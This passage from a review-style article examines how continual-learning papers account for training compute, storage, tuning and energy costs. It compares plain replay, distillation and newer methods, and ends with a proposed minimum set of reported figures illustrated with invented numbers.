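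Distillation seems to lose mainly because it needs more training than the budget allows. On the landmarks, it finished 11.4 points behind plain replay with 40 iterations per step and 3.9 points behind with 400. Plain replay was still ahead with 1,200 iterations, but that is only about three passes through the stored photos at the last step. Some methods in the ImageNet comparison by Harun and colleagues made 60 to 160 passes at each step, so these results are weak evidence about budgets that large.

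Using compute to choose examples did not help either. K-means selection, which picks a varied set of images, did clearly worse than random selection. Training only on the newest images made the model forget ImageNet-1K.

Prabhu and colleagues conclude that no traditional method beats a baseline that samples uniformly from storage. But on the shuffled ImageNet stream, sampling equally from every class, a simple technique from earlier work, beat uniform sampling by 2.5 points. They then used class-balanced sampling as the "plain" baseline against distillation. The winner in the table above is therefore replay with class-balanced sampling, a small improvement that adds almost no compute.

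Last-layer corrections adjust the network's final layer, which can otherwise be biased towards some classes. They need almost no extra compute, but none consistently beat plain replay. Splitting the landmark stream into 200 steps instead of 20, with the same total budget, didn't help distillation. With 200 steps, plain replay had ten iterations per step and distillation had seven, and plain replay still did better.

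On the shuffled ImageNet stream, a single training run after all the data had arrived, using the whole compute budget, beat every continual method, including plain replay. Continual learning is therefore worth its loss of accuracy only if someone needs an up-to-date model before then, as in the energy comparisons.

#### Training only the last layer

Training only the last layer of a network avoids the backward pass through the frozen layers, so the same compute allows about three times as many iterations. On the landmarks dataset, Prabhu and colleagues compared 300 iterations of last-layer training with 100 iterations of full training.

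| Starting model | Final gap behind full training |
|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet-1K | 23.7 points |
| Trained on Instagram photos and ImageNet-1K | 9.5 points |

The stronger starting model only narrowed the gap, but training just its last layer was still 8.1 points more accurate on average than fully training the weaker model. Someone who can download a strong model should probably do so before choosing a continual-learning method. The budget again excludes pre-training, which here used roughly a billion Instagram photos.

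### Can everyone store all the old data?

Plain replay won under rules that suit it, because the test assumes that storage is cheap and that keeping old data is allowed.

The argument about price is convincing for typical experiments. Prabhu and colleagues calculate that storing CLEAR, a continual-learning dataset, costs a few cents a month in the cloud, while a typical training run on it costs about $100. But their own experiments use much less training and more data, which makes storage more important:

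| Dataset | Storage per month | Training, whole stream | Months until storage costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | $2 | $10 | 5 |
| ImageNet streams | $10 | $35 | 3.5 |

Anyone who rents cloud storage for years could therefore spend more on storing the data than on training with these small budgets. Buying a disk is much cheaper. Verwimp and colleagues put the price at about $11 per terabyte for a disk that can last ten years, so storing the 400 gigabytes of ImageNet data would cost less than $5.

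Verwimp's group also estimates that disks to store a larger version of ImageNet cost about a fiftieth as much as training a large vision transformer on it once. The estimate appears to use another model's training time, because its figure of 3.5 days on eight P100 GPUs matches Transformer (Big), the 2017 translation model. The true ratio could be very different, although storage would probably still cost less than training.

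Privacy is a stronger reason to limit storage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, point out that data rules often forbid companies from keeping users' raw data for long. They add that robots and small devices may have to learn from each example as it arrives, without storing it.

Prabhu and colleagues reply that storing a few old examples breaks a ban on keeping data just as storing many does. Deleting the examples may not be enough, because trained models retain information about them, and researchers have reconstructed training images from a model alone. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that forgetting may even be desirable if the aim is privacy.

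This is a good argument against the common benchmark rule of keeping 20 images per class, which is too many when privacy rules forbid storing any and needlessly few when storage is plentiful. But it doesn't support plain replay. A company that may not keep old examples can't use replay and has to choose among methods that store none, such as prompts or frozen features. On a small device, memory is physically limited, however cheap cloud storage is.

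### What equal iterations leave unequal

Prabhu's group set the budget in iterations rather than hours so that slow code or a different GPU wouldn't affect the results. But an iteration count covers only training.

Testing can take longer than training. *CaLLM* (2026), which presents a way to keep adapting a language model, reports an online run in which the model was tested on each new chunk of data before learning from it. The run took 19.3 hours, of which testing took 13.9 and training 3.6. A method that halved the training time would shorten the whole run by only about 9%. Some of that testing is for research and wouldn't happen in practice, but a user who needs to check every update would still have to run it.

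Methods given the same amount of training can also use different amounts of memory. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) adds a technique to existing methods that splits the usual number of training epochs into two phases, so the total stays the same. But the technique roughly doubles the memory that the original method needs for old examples or old copies of the model.

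*DuoCL* (2026) sets the budget according to how fast data arrive. If a device can do P operations per second and receives r examples per second in batches of b, the budget for each batch is:

Available operations = P × b ÷ r

Suppose a device can do 2 trillion operations per second and receives 20 images per second in batches of ten. A new batch arrives every half-second, so the device can do 1 trillion operations per batch. A method that needs 3 trillion operations per batch can learn from only one batch in three. It can't queue the others, because the queue would eventually outgrow the memory limit. The test still counts the model's accuracy on the skipped batches.

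This budget includes forward passes as well as backward ones, and it makes the penalty for a slow method easy to understand. But it relies on operation counts, which can predict running time poorly when methods differ in design.

### Fixing the accuracy instead of the budget

A comparison can also fix the accuracy and ask how much training each method needs to reach it. Verwimp and colleagues do this in their tests of updating an old model, using a relative speed-up:

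L_r = steps from scratch to reach accuracy a ÷ steps with the other method to reach r% of a

Here, a is the final accuracy of a model trained from scratch on all the data. If L₁₀₀ is 2, the other method matches that accuracy in half as many steps. The measure works only if every step takes the same amount of compute, so all methods use the same network and batch size.

In most tests, continuing to train the old model was no faster than starting again. The table compares this approach with the group's four changes, described in the previous section, with the learning rate lowered across half the usual number of steps.

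| Dataset | Old + new classes | L₁₀₀, simply continuing | L₁₀₀, four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 + 2 | Never reached | 2.9 |
| Adaptiope, product photos | 100 + 23 | 1.02 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80 + 20 | Never reached | 3.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | 180 + 20 | Never reached | 2.8 |

Continuing to train the old model worked better when the new data showed the same classes in a different style. In a test that added customers' photos to a shop's pictures of the same kinds of product, simply continuing was nearly as fast as the full method, but its final accuracy was considerably lower.

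The old model speeds up training most when little has changed. On CIFAR-100, the best speed-up was 4.5 times when ten of the 100 classes were new, and 2.3 times when 70 were new. These speed-ups are measured against a from-scratch baseline strengthened with the parameter penalty, one of the four changes.

With that stronger baseline, halving the training from scratch cut accuracy only from 67.9% to 67.1%. Someone willing to lose 0.8 points could therefore halve the computation without using the old model. Much of the measured speed-up comes from requiring the last percentage point of accuracy, which takes a lot of computation to reach from scratch. L₉₉ needs careful interpretation for the same reason. An ordinary model trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 has an L₉₉ of 1.33 when compared with itself, because it reaches 99% of its final accuracy well before training ends.

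The measure also excludes the compute already spent on training the old model. Suppose that training from scratch on all 100 classes takes 1 unit of compute and that training the old model, which knows 70 of them, took 0.7. With the paper's headline speed-up of 2.7, the update takes 0.37. Someone who already has the old model saves 63% compared with starting again. But the two stages together take 1.07 units, slightly more than waiting for all the data and training once. Someone deciding whether to train in stages should therefore count both stages.

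### Newer challengers to plain replay

Cho and colleagues compared methods at several storage levels. They did not give every method the same training time, but plain replay took the least, so a method that is no more accurate than replay would also lose to it at equal compute. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs.

| Method | 4% of old data stored | 40% stored | 80% stored |
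|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6% | 71.6% | 75.7% |
| BiC (distillation, last-layer correction) | 53.7% | 69.2% | 72.5% |
| WA (distillation, last-layer correction) | 61.3% | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| DER (growing network) | 64.0% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| Weight Space Consolidation | 52.2% | 74.5% | 77.7% |

As storage grew, FOSTER's lead over plain replay shrank and the leads of BiC, WA and DER disappeared, even though DER takes much longer to train. This fits Prabhu's result and explains why papers that allow only a small store of examples reach the opposite conclusion.

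Weight Space Consolidation, the low-compute method from Cho's group, beat plain replay at every storage level. This is the best evidence here that plain replay can lose a fair comparison. On ImageNet-100, with almost half the old data stored, the method scored 82.6% and plain replay scored 81.1%.

Much of the method's advantage comes from averaging the model's parameters during training. With 16% of the old CIFAR-100 data stored, plain replay reached 63.8% accuracy. Averaging alone raised this to 65.0%, and adding the pull towards earlier parameter values raised it to 66.5%. The pull did not help on its own. Averaging can also improve ordinary training, so a comparison with retraining from scratch should use it for both.

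#### Equal backward passes

Lefebvre, Duffner and Lefort (2026), in *CLIMB*, compared methods that learn from a stream of unlabelled images. They held two things equal, the number of stored images (2,500) and the number of cumulative backward passes, a measure they took from earlier work:

Cumulative backward passes = versions of each image × images per step × number of steps

Each step used ten new images and 128 stored ones, with two altered versions of each. On CIFAR-100, about 13,500 steps give 2 × 138 × 13,500 ≈ 3.7 million passes.

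CLIMB groups similar images and keeps some from each group. To test this memory, Lefebvre and colleagues swapped it for simpler ones and left everything else in the method the same. These are the final accuracies on ImageNet-100 with the classes split into 20 batches:

| What the memory keeps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Groups of similar images (CLIMB) | 52.9% |
| The most recent images | 51.0% |
| The least redundant images | 51.0% |
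| A random sample of the whole stream | 48.6% |

Random storage came last, so which data a method keeps can matter when storage is limited. In Prabhu's test, by contrast, methods kept all the data and only chose which to train on. The advantage also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, CLIMB's final accuracy (44.1%) was about the same as the simpler MinRed's (43.9%).

Counting only backward passes understates the compute distillation uses, because it leaves out the forward pass through the reference model. In CLIMB, distillation raised accuracy from 50.8% to 52.9% with the same number of backward passes, but by a rough count it also added up to about 30% more computation. Keeping total compute equal would mean cutting up to almost a quarter of the training steps, and some or all of the two-point gain might disappear.

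Methods with the same number of backward passes still took different amounts of time. On ImageNet-100, CLIMB took 2.6 to 3 hours longer than its closest rival, CLA-E, which belongs to a group of methods that took 4 to 14 hours. SCALE took three to four times as long as CLIMB, probably because of the way it updates its memory.

#### Equal memory

*LibContinual* is a software library with 19 continual-learning methods and a common memory budget in megabytes. The budget covers stored images, stored features, copies of old models, added parameters and prompts. A method that stores images can therefore be compared with one that stores extra layers, but the budget doesn't equalise compute.

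Methods built on pre-trained models look very efficient by this measure. RanPAC, which uses frozen features, reached 90.6% on CIFAR-100 with 16 MB. L2P, which uses prompts, needed over 440 MB and did worse than another prompt method that used less than 4% of that.

However, the budget excludes the main network. The vision transformer behind RanPAC has about 80 million parameters, which take up roughly 320 MB at four bytes each. The CIFAR-100 training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 bytes each, or about 154 MB. A device with room for RanPAC's network could instead hold every training image twice, along with a small classifier. RanPAC would probably still be more accurate, but on this dataset it is not the method that needs the least memory.

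The ranking also depends on how the test groups the data. In an experiment with five datasets, including handwritten digits, clothing and photographs, RanPAC's accuracy was 87.1% when each batch came from a single dataset but 58.0% when every batch mixed classes from several. iCaRL, which combines replay with distillation, scored 81.2% and 81.8% respectively. Replay may therefore be the safer choice when new data arrive in no particular order.

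#### Language models

Replay has worked well in continual pre-training, where developers keep training a language model on new text. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes replay as widely used and often effective. One project in the survey made a Japanese model by training the mostly English LLaMA 2 on a mixture of Japanese and English text. Replay also limited forgetting best in the *TiC-LM* tests by Li and colleagues, which gave each method the same number of tokens.

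*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* found that replaying old text was a better use of compute than a larger model when old text made up 25% of the training data. Raising the share to 50% still helped, but less than spending the same compute on a larger model would have.

Replay takes more compute as the share of old text grows, which helps to explain this. If a quarter of each batch is old text, a model needs a third more training to get through all the new text than it would without replay. If half is old, it needs twice as much.

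The same study found a benefit from meta-experience replay, a variant that favours updates that suit both old and new data. Like class-balanced sampling and Weight Space Consolidation, it improves replay by adding something that takes little compute.

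## What do the cost figures in incremental-learning papers leave out?

Training times in papers on new continual-learning methods can be accurate and still not show that a method saves anything. The examples below come from four papers published in 2025 and 2026. They illustrate current practice but are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each omission is. Three of the papers give times for CIFAR-100, with its classes arriving in ten or 20 batches:

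| Method | Training time | Rival's time | Runs behind each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProNC | 147 s per batch | 151 s (plain replay) | Not stated |
| PCL | 165 s in total | 973 s (VRMCL) | 5 |
| CIRCLE | 2.0 min in total | 9.3 min (ACIL) | 3 |

None of the three gives a time for training an ordinary network jointly on all the data, or for tuning.

### ProNC: seconds per epoch

*Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ProNC, which gives every class a target direction in the network's internal representation. ProNC spaces these directions as far apart as possible and adds more as new classes arrive. It also uses replay and distillation. With 500 stored images, it reached 48.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.4% for plain replay.

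A training epoch took 2.91 seconds with ProNC and 3.03 with plain replay, both on an RTX 4090 GPU. Wang and colleagues conclude that ProNC is more efficient than every replay method they tested except iCaRL. The gap supports this for DER++, which took 5.03 seconds, but a 4% lead over plain replay is weak evidence without the spread between runs.

ProNC was no slower than plain replay, which is also odd because distillation's extra forward pass should add about a third to the computation. All methods used the same batch size and number of epochs, but replay programs can differ in how many stored images they add to each step. Such a difference might explain both this result and why iCaRL took only 1.60 seconds. Wang and colleagues credit iCaRL's simpler loss function, but calculating a loss for 100 classes takes very little computation compared with running an image through ResNet-18, so a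 simpler loss couldn't halve the time. Readers need to know how many images each method processed to interpret seconds per epoch.

The missing time for joint retraining can be roughly estimated. ProNC trained for 50 epochs on each of ten batches of 5,000 new images, which took about 1,470 seconds in total. Training once on all 50,000 images for 50 epochs would process each new image equally often, without replay or distillation, so it should take no longer. ProNC therefore saves time only if the model must be up to date before all the data have arrived.

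ProNC's tuning may have taken far longer than its training. Wang and colleagues chose five settings by grid search, and the values they list make 5 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 1,260 combinations. Trying all of them on CIFAR-100 would take one GPU about 21 days. ProNC trains 48 seconds faster than plain replay per full sequence, so it would need about 39,000 sequences to recover that time. Wang and colleagues may have tried far fewer combinations, and plain replay needs tuning too, but they don't report how many combinations they tried for either method.

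They also compared ProNC with two methods that train for longer, and reported that it was more accurate "with an even shorter training time". ProNC took less than half as long as either method on CIFAR-100, but on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was slower than one of the two at each storage size.

### PCL: a speed-up over one rival

*Parabolic Continual Learning* (Yang, Hasan and Tarokh, 2025) reports a much larger gap. Its method, PCL, pairs up new and stored images, draws a random path between the two images in each pair, and trains the model on points along the path. On an RTX 6000 GPU, PCL took 165 seconds (standard deviation 2.6). VRMCL, the strongest earlier method in the paper's comparison, took 973 seconds (standard deviation 10).

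This is good evidence that PCL trains almost six times as fast as VRMCL on that machine. Their accuracies on CIFAR-100 were similar. PCL had the higher final accuracy (20.5% against 19.3%), and VRMCL had the higher average over the whole sequence. On TinyImageNet, VRMCL's final accuracy was two percentage points higher, but Yang and colleagues give no times for that dataset.

The PCL paper times only one of 13 rival methods, VRMCL. It acknowledges that drawing the paths takes more computation than other replay methods need. Each path has five points, including the two real images at its ends, so PCL may process up to five times as many images as plain replay. Plain replay reached 13.9%, and MixupER, a variant that blends pairs of images without random paths, reached 18.0%. These two methods might do better if they also had 165 seconds, for example by making several updates per new batch.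 Without that test, readers can't tell whether PCL's lead over them comes from the paths or from extra training.

### CIRCLE: training only a classifier

*Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (Jučas and Pan, 2026) presents CIRCLE, a method that avoids most of the computation of training. CIRCLE passes each image through several networks with fixed random parameters and fits a simple classifier to the outputs. The classifier needs only running totals, such as the number of images in each class and the sum of the network outputs for those images, so the final model is the same however the data are split into batches.

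The table compares CIRCLE with methods that store no old images and start without a pre-trained model. It gives total training times and final accuracies with 20 batches. ACIL and FeCAM train a network on the first batch and then freeze it, while EFC++ keeps training it.

| Method | CIFAR-100, minutes | CIFAR-100, accuracy | TinyImageNet, minutes | TinyImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCLE | 2.0 | 45.3% | 11.5 | 30.8% |
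| ACIL | 9.3 | 33.2% | 52.9 | 20.9% |
| FeCAM | 15.5 | 23.1% | 26.1 | 27.8% |
| EFC++ | 98.4 | 42.1% | 310.0 | 35.2% |

Of the three papers, the CIRCLE paper has the strongest evidence of a saving over other methods. CIRCLE was 4.5 times as fast as the next-fastest method on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 times as fast on TinyImageNet. It was also more accurate than the next-fastest method on both datasets, and its times varied by only about 2% between runs.

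The result depends on the number of batches. With ten batches, EFC++ reached 52.7% on CIFAR-100, while CIRCLE stayed at 45.3%. With 100, EFC++ fell to 16.4%. Jučas and Pan recommend CIRCLE only for long sequences, but their timing table covers only the 20-batch setting.

The timing table also omits an ordinary network trained once at the end, which would probably take longer to train than CIRCLE but be much more accurate. Verwimp and colleagues' ResNet-18, for example, reached 65.9% on CIFAR-100 when trained from scratch. The times exclude tuning, which Jučas and Pan did separately for every dataset and number of batches. They also warn that CIRCLE may be slower than competing methods at classifying single images, because each image has to pass through several networks.

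CIRCLE's results also suggest that PCL's comparison lacked an accurate baseline that needs little compute. Both methods can learn from a single pass through the data, but CIRCLE stored no images and was more than twice as accurate on CIFAR-100 as PCL, which stored 1,000. The two set-ups differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. CIRCLE came later than PCL, but its type of classifier dates from 2020.

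### When training stops early

A method can do more work per epoch and still finish sooner if it needs fewer epochs. This can happen with early stopping, which ends training once the model stops improving. *Remember Past, Anticipate Future* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses early stopping to train DAEDCMD, which detects misinformation in posts with text and images. DAEDCMD learns from one group of news events at a time and moves to the next after five epochs in a row without a better score.

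Suppose the original model takes 40 seconds per epoch and stops after 20 epochs, while an extended version takes 50 seconds per epoch and stops after 14. The extended version takes 25% longer per epoch but finishes in 700 seconds, compared with 800 for the original. If a different random seed delays the extended version's best score by three epochs, it takes 850 seconds, longer than the original.

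With early stopping, authors need to repeat the whole run and report the number of epochs as well as the time, because an average time per epoch would hide both the time saved by stopping early and the variation between runs. The stopping rule should be the same for every method, and the total should include the testing after each epoch and the final five epochs that brought no improvement.

### One experiment or years of updating

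A model in service may need updating for years, but most published figures cover a single experiment. *A robust methodology for long-term sustainability evaluation of Machine Learning models* (Paz-Ruza, Gama and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that simulates long-term use. Examples arrive one at a time, and the model must predict each label before receiving it. Batch models, which train on a whole dataset at once, retrain from scratch on all the data whenever the amount has grown by 50%. Streaming models update after every example. The test adds up the emissions from all this training and prediction.

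They tried it on nine datasets, counting one set of film ratings twice because it served for two tasks. The models included groups of decision trees, neural networks and recommender systems. They compared the cumulative emissions with two common ways of measuring a single experiment:

- **Holdout:** The researcher trains the model once on part of the data and tests it on the rest. This severely understated the long-run emissions.
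- **Ten-fold cross-validation:** The researcher divides the data into ten parts and trains ten models, leaving out a different part each time. This severely overstated them.

Paz-Ruza and colleagues show these results as curves and don't say by what factor each measurement was wrong, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. Suppose that the cost of training is proportional to the amount of data, and that the latest run costs 1 unit. If the data grow by 50% each time, the run before it cost 1/1.5, the one before that 1/1.5², and so on. Over many runs, the total approaches:

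1 + 1/1.5 + 1/1.5² + … = 3

A holdout experiment takes at most 1 unit of computation, and ten-fold cross-validation takes 10 × 0.9 = 9. In the long run, training takes about three times as much computation as the holdout experiment and a third as much as cross-validation.

But the total depends on how often the model is retrained. If the data grow by a fraction g between runs, the total approaches (1 + g)/g:

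| Growth between runs | Total cost of all runs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 12.5% | 9 |
| 10% | 11 |

By this estimate, cross-validation overstates the resources used for training in the long run only if the data grow by more than 12.5% between runs. With more frequent retraining, it would understate them too, so the finding about cross-validation depends partly on the choice of 50%. The estimate excludes predictions, which would raise the long-run total, especially for models that need a lot of computation to make them.

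Measurements of single neural-network runs also varied widely. Paz-Ruza and colleagues attribute this mainly to early stopping, which makes some runs much longer than others. Adding up many runs evens out these differences.

In the experiments, the data didn't change in character over time, correct labels arrived immediately, and storage was unlimited. In practice, changing data might force more frequent retraining, and late labels would delay it. The emissions figures use one fixed carbon intensity, whereas a real model's emissions over several years would depend on changes in the electricity supply. Most models ran with default settings, so the totals include little or no tuning.

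The test can compare batch and streaming models, but Paz-Ruza and colleagues did not set out to find which is better. Their results show that a single experiment is a poor guide to long-run resource use, but they do not show that incremental learning uses fewer resources.

### Savings too small to matter

The failure-prediction study by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues covers more of the cost than the timing examples do. They searched for the best settings again at every retraining and included the energy used by those searches in their totals. They also repeated the experiments with 30 random seeds, or five for the Google data, which needed more computation, and shuffled the order of the runs. Their totals leave out the energy used for data preparation, which they expected to be similar for every method.

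The percentage savings were sometimes large, but they amounted to little energy. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues estimate that the 44% saving from drift-triggered retraining on the Alibaba data would come to about 1,000 kilojoules over a year. That is 0.28 kWh, less than a 300 W GPU uses in an hour. The estimate depends on the data changing as often during the rest of the year as in the month they tested.

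Small energy savings may not be worth any loss of accuracy. On the Google data, training on the full history instead of only recent data took 130 to 222 kilojoules more over two weeks. It raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points of ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks failures above non-failures. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues recommend discarding the old data because the gain is small. But the extra energy is at most 0.06 kWh, which costs about a cent. If the predictions prevent even a few failed jobs, the full history is probably the better choice. Discarding data makes more sense for models that take far more energy to train.

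### The cost of an outdated model

A decision about retraining has to weigh its cost against the cost of mistakes. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, combine the two in one formula:

Total cost = e × N × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods)

Here e is the cost of one error, N is the number of predictions per period, and α is the cost of one retraining divided by e × N. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a month, each error costs $0.50, and retraining costs $500. Then e × N is $5,000 and α is 0.1. Retraining is worthwhile if the reductions in the monthly error rate add up to more than 10 percentage points before the next retraining, for example if the rate is 3 points lower for four months.

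Regol and colleagues also present UPF, a method that decides when to retrain by forecasting the error rates of current and future models. They compared it with CARA, an earlier method that also considers cost, and ADWIN, which retrains whenever it detects a change in the data. The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall. Costs are in units of e × N, and the first row is the best schedule possible with knowledge of the future.

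| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |

ADWIN doesn't take retraining cost into account, so it retrains equally often whether that cost is low or high. It did better than CARA when the cost was low and worse when it was high. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues' drift-triggered schedules have the same weakness, because drift triggers an update whether or not the benefit justifies the cost.

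UPF has a clear advantage when the retraining cost is low, but not when it is high. At α = 0.9, neither CARA nor the best possible schedule ever retrains, so their costs should be identical. The table lists them as 2.78 and 2.68, perhaps because the averages come from different trials. This difference of 0.10 is as large as UPF's lead over CARA. Regol and colleagues also say that UPF consistently beat the other methods on seven datasets, but CARA had a slightly lower cost on one of them, the flight-delay dataset.

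Under this formula, cheaper updates may not reduce total spending on updates. When α falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the best schedule goes from no retraining to 5.6 retrainings, so spending on retraining rises from 0 to 0.56. The extra spending is still worthwhile, because average accuracy rises from 66% to 83% and the total cost falls. But a paper that reports only the cost of each update would suggest a saving of almost 90%. If most of the retraining cost is for computing, energy use could rise too. Retraining also involves cleaning data and checking and deploying the new model, and an incremental method may not reduce those costs.

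### The minimum figures

To check whether an incremental method saves anything, a reader needs four figures for each of three methods: the new method, plain replay with the same training time, and joint retraining once at the end. This example, with invented numbers, assumes ten equal batches of data and one machine for everything:

| Method | Final accuracy | Training time, whole sequence (hours) | Tuning time (hours) | Time per 1,000 predictions (seconds) |
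|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 70% ± 0.5 | 4.0 ± 0.2 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Plain replay | 67% ± 0.5 | 4.0 ± 0.2 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Joint retraining, once | 75% ± 0.5 | 5.0 ± 0.2 | 50 | 2.0 |

The authors would also have to state which chip they used and how many, the batch size, the amount of old data stored, and the number of complete runs in each average. For a claim about energy, they would report the energy measured during training, prediction and tuning instead of the time each took.

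A reader could then work out the following:

- **Savings:** Joint retraining after every batch would take 5.5 × 5 = 27.5 hours, so the new method saves 23.5 hours. Compared with one joint run at the end, it saves only one hour and is 5 points less accurate.
- **Tuning:** The new method took 70 more hours to tune than joint retraining. It makes up for this after three complete sequences if the alternative is retraining after every batch, but only after 70 if the alternative is a single run at the end.
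- **Later use:** Each 1,000 predictions take an extra 0.4 seconds. Even without counting tuning, the one-hour saving over a single joint run is gone after 9 million predictions.
- **Source of the gain:** Plain replay had the same training time, so the new method's 3-point lead doesn't come from longer training. It could still come partly from more tuning, since the new method had three times as much.

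If the model must be accurate throughout the sequence, authors should also report its accuracy after every update. If privacy rules forbid keeping old data, a method that stores none should replace plain replay in the table. A joint run on a public dataset would still show how much the restriction lowers accuracy.
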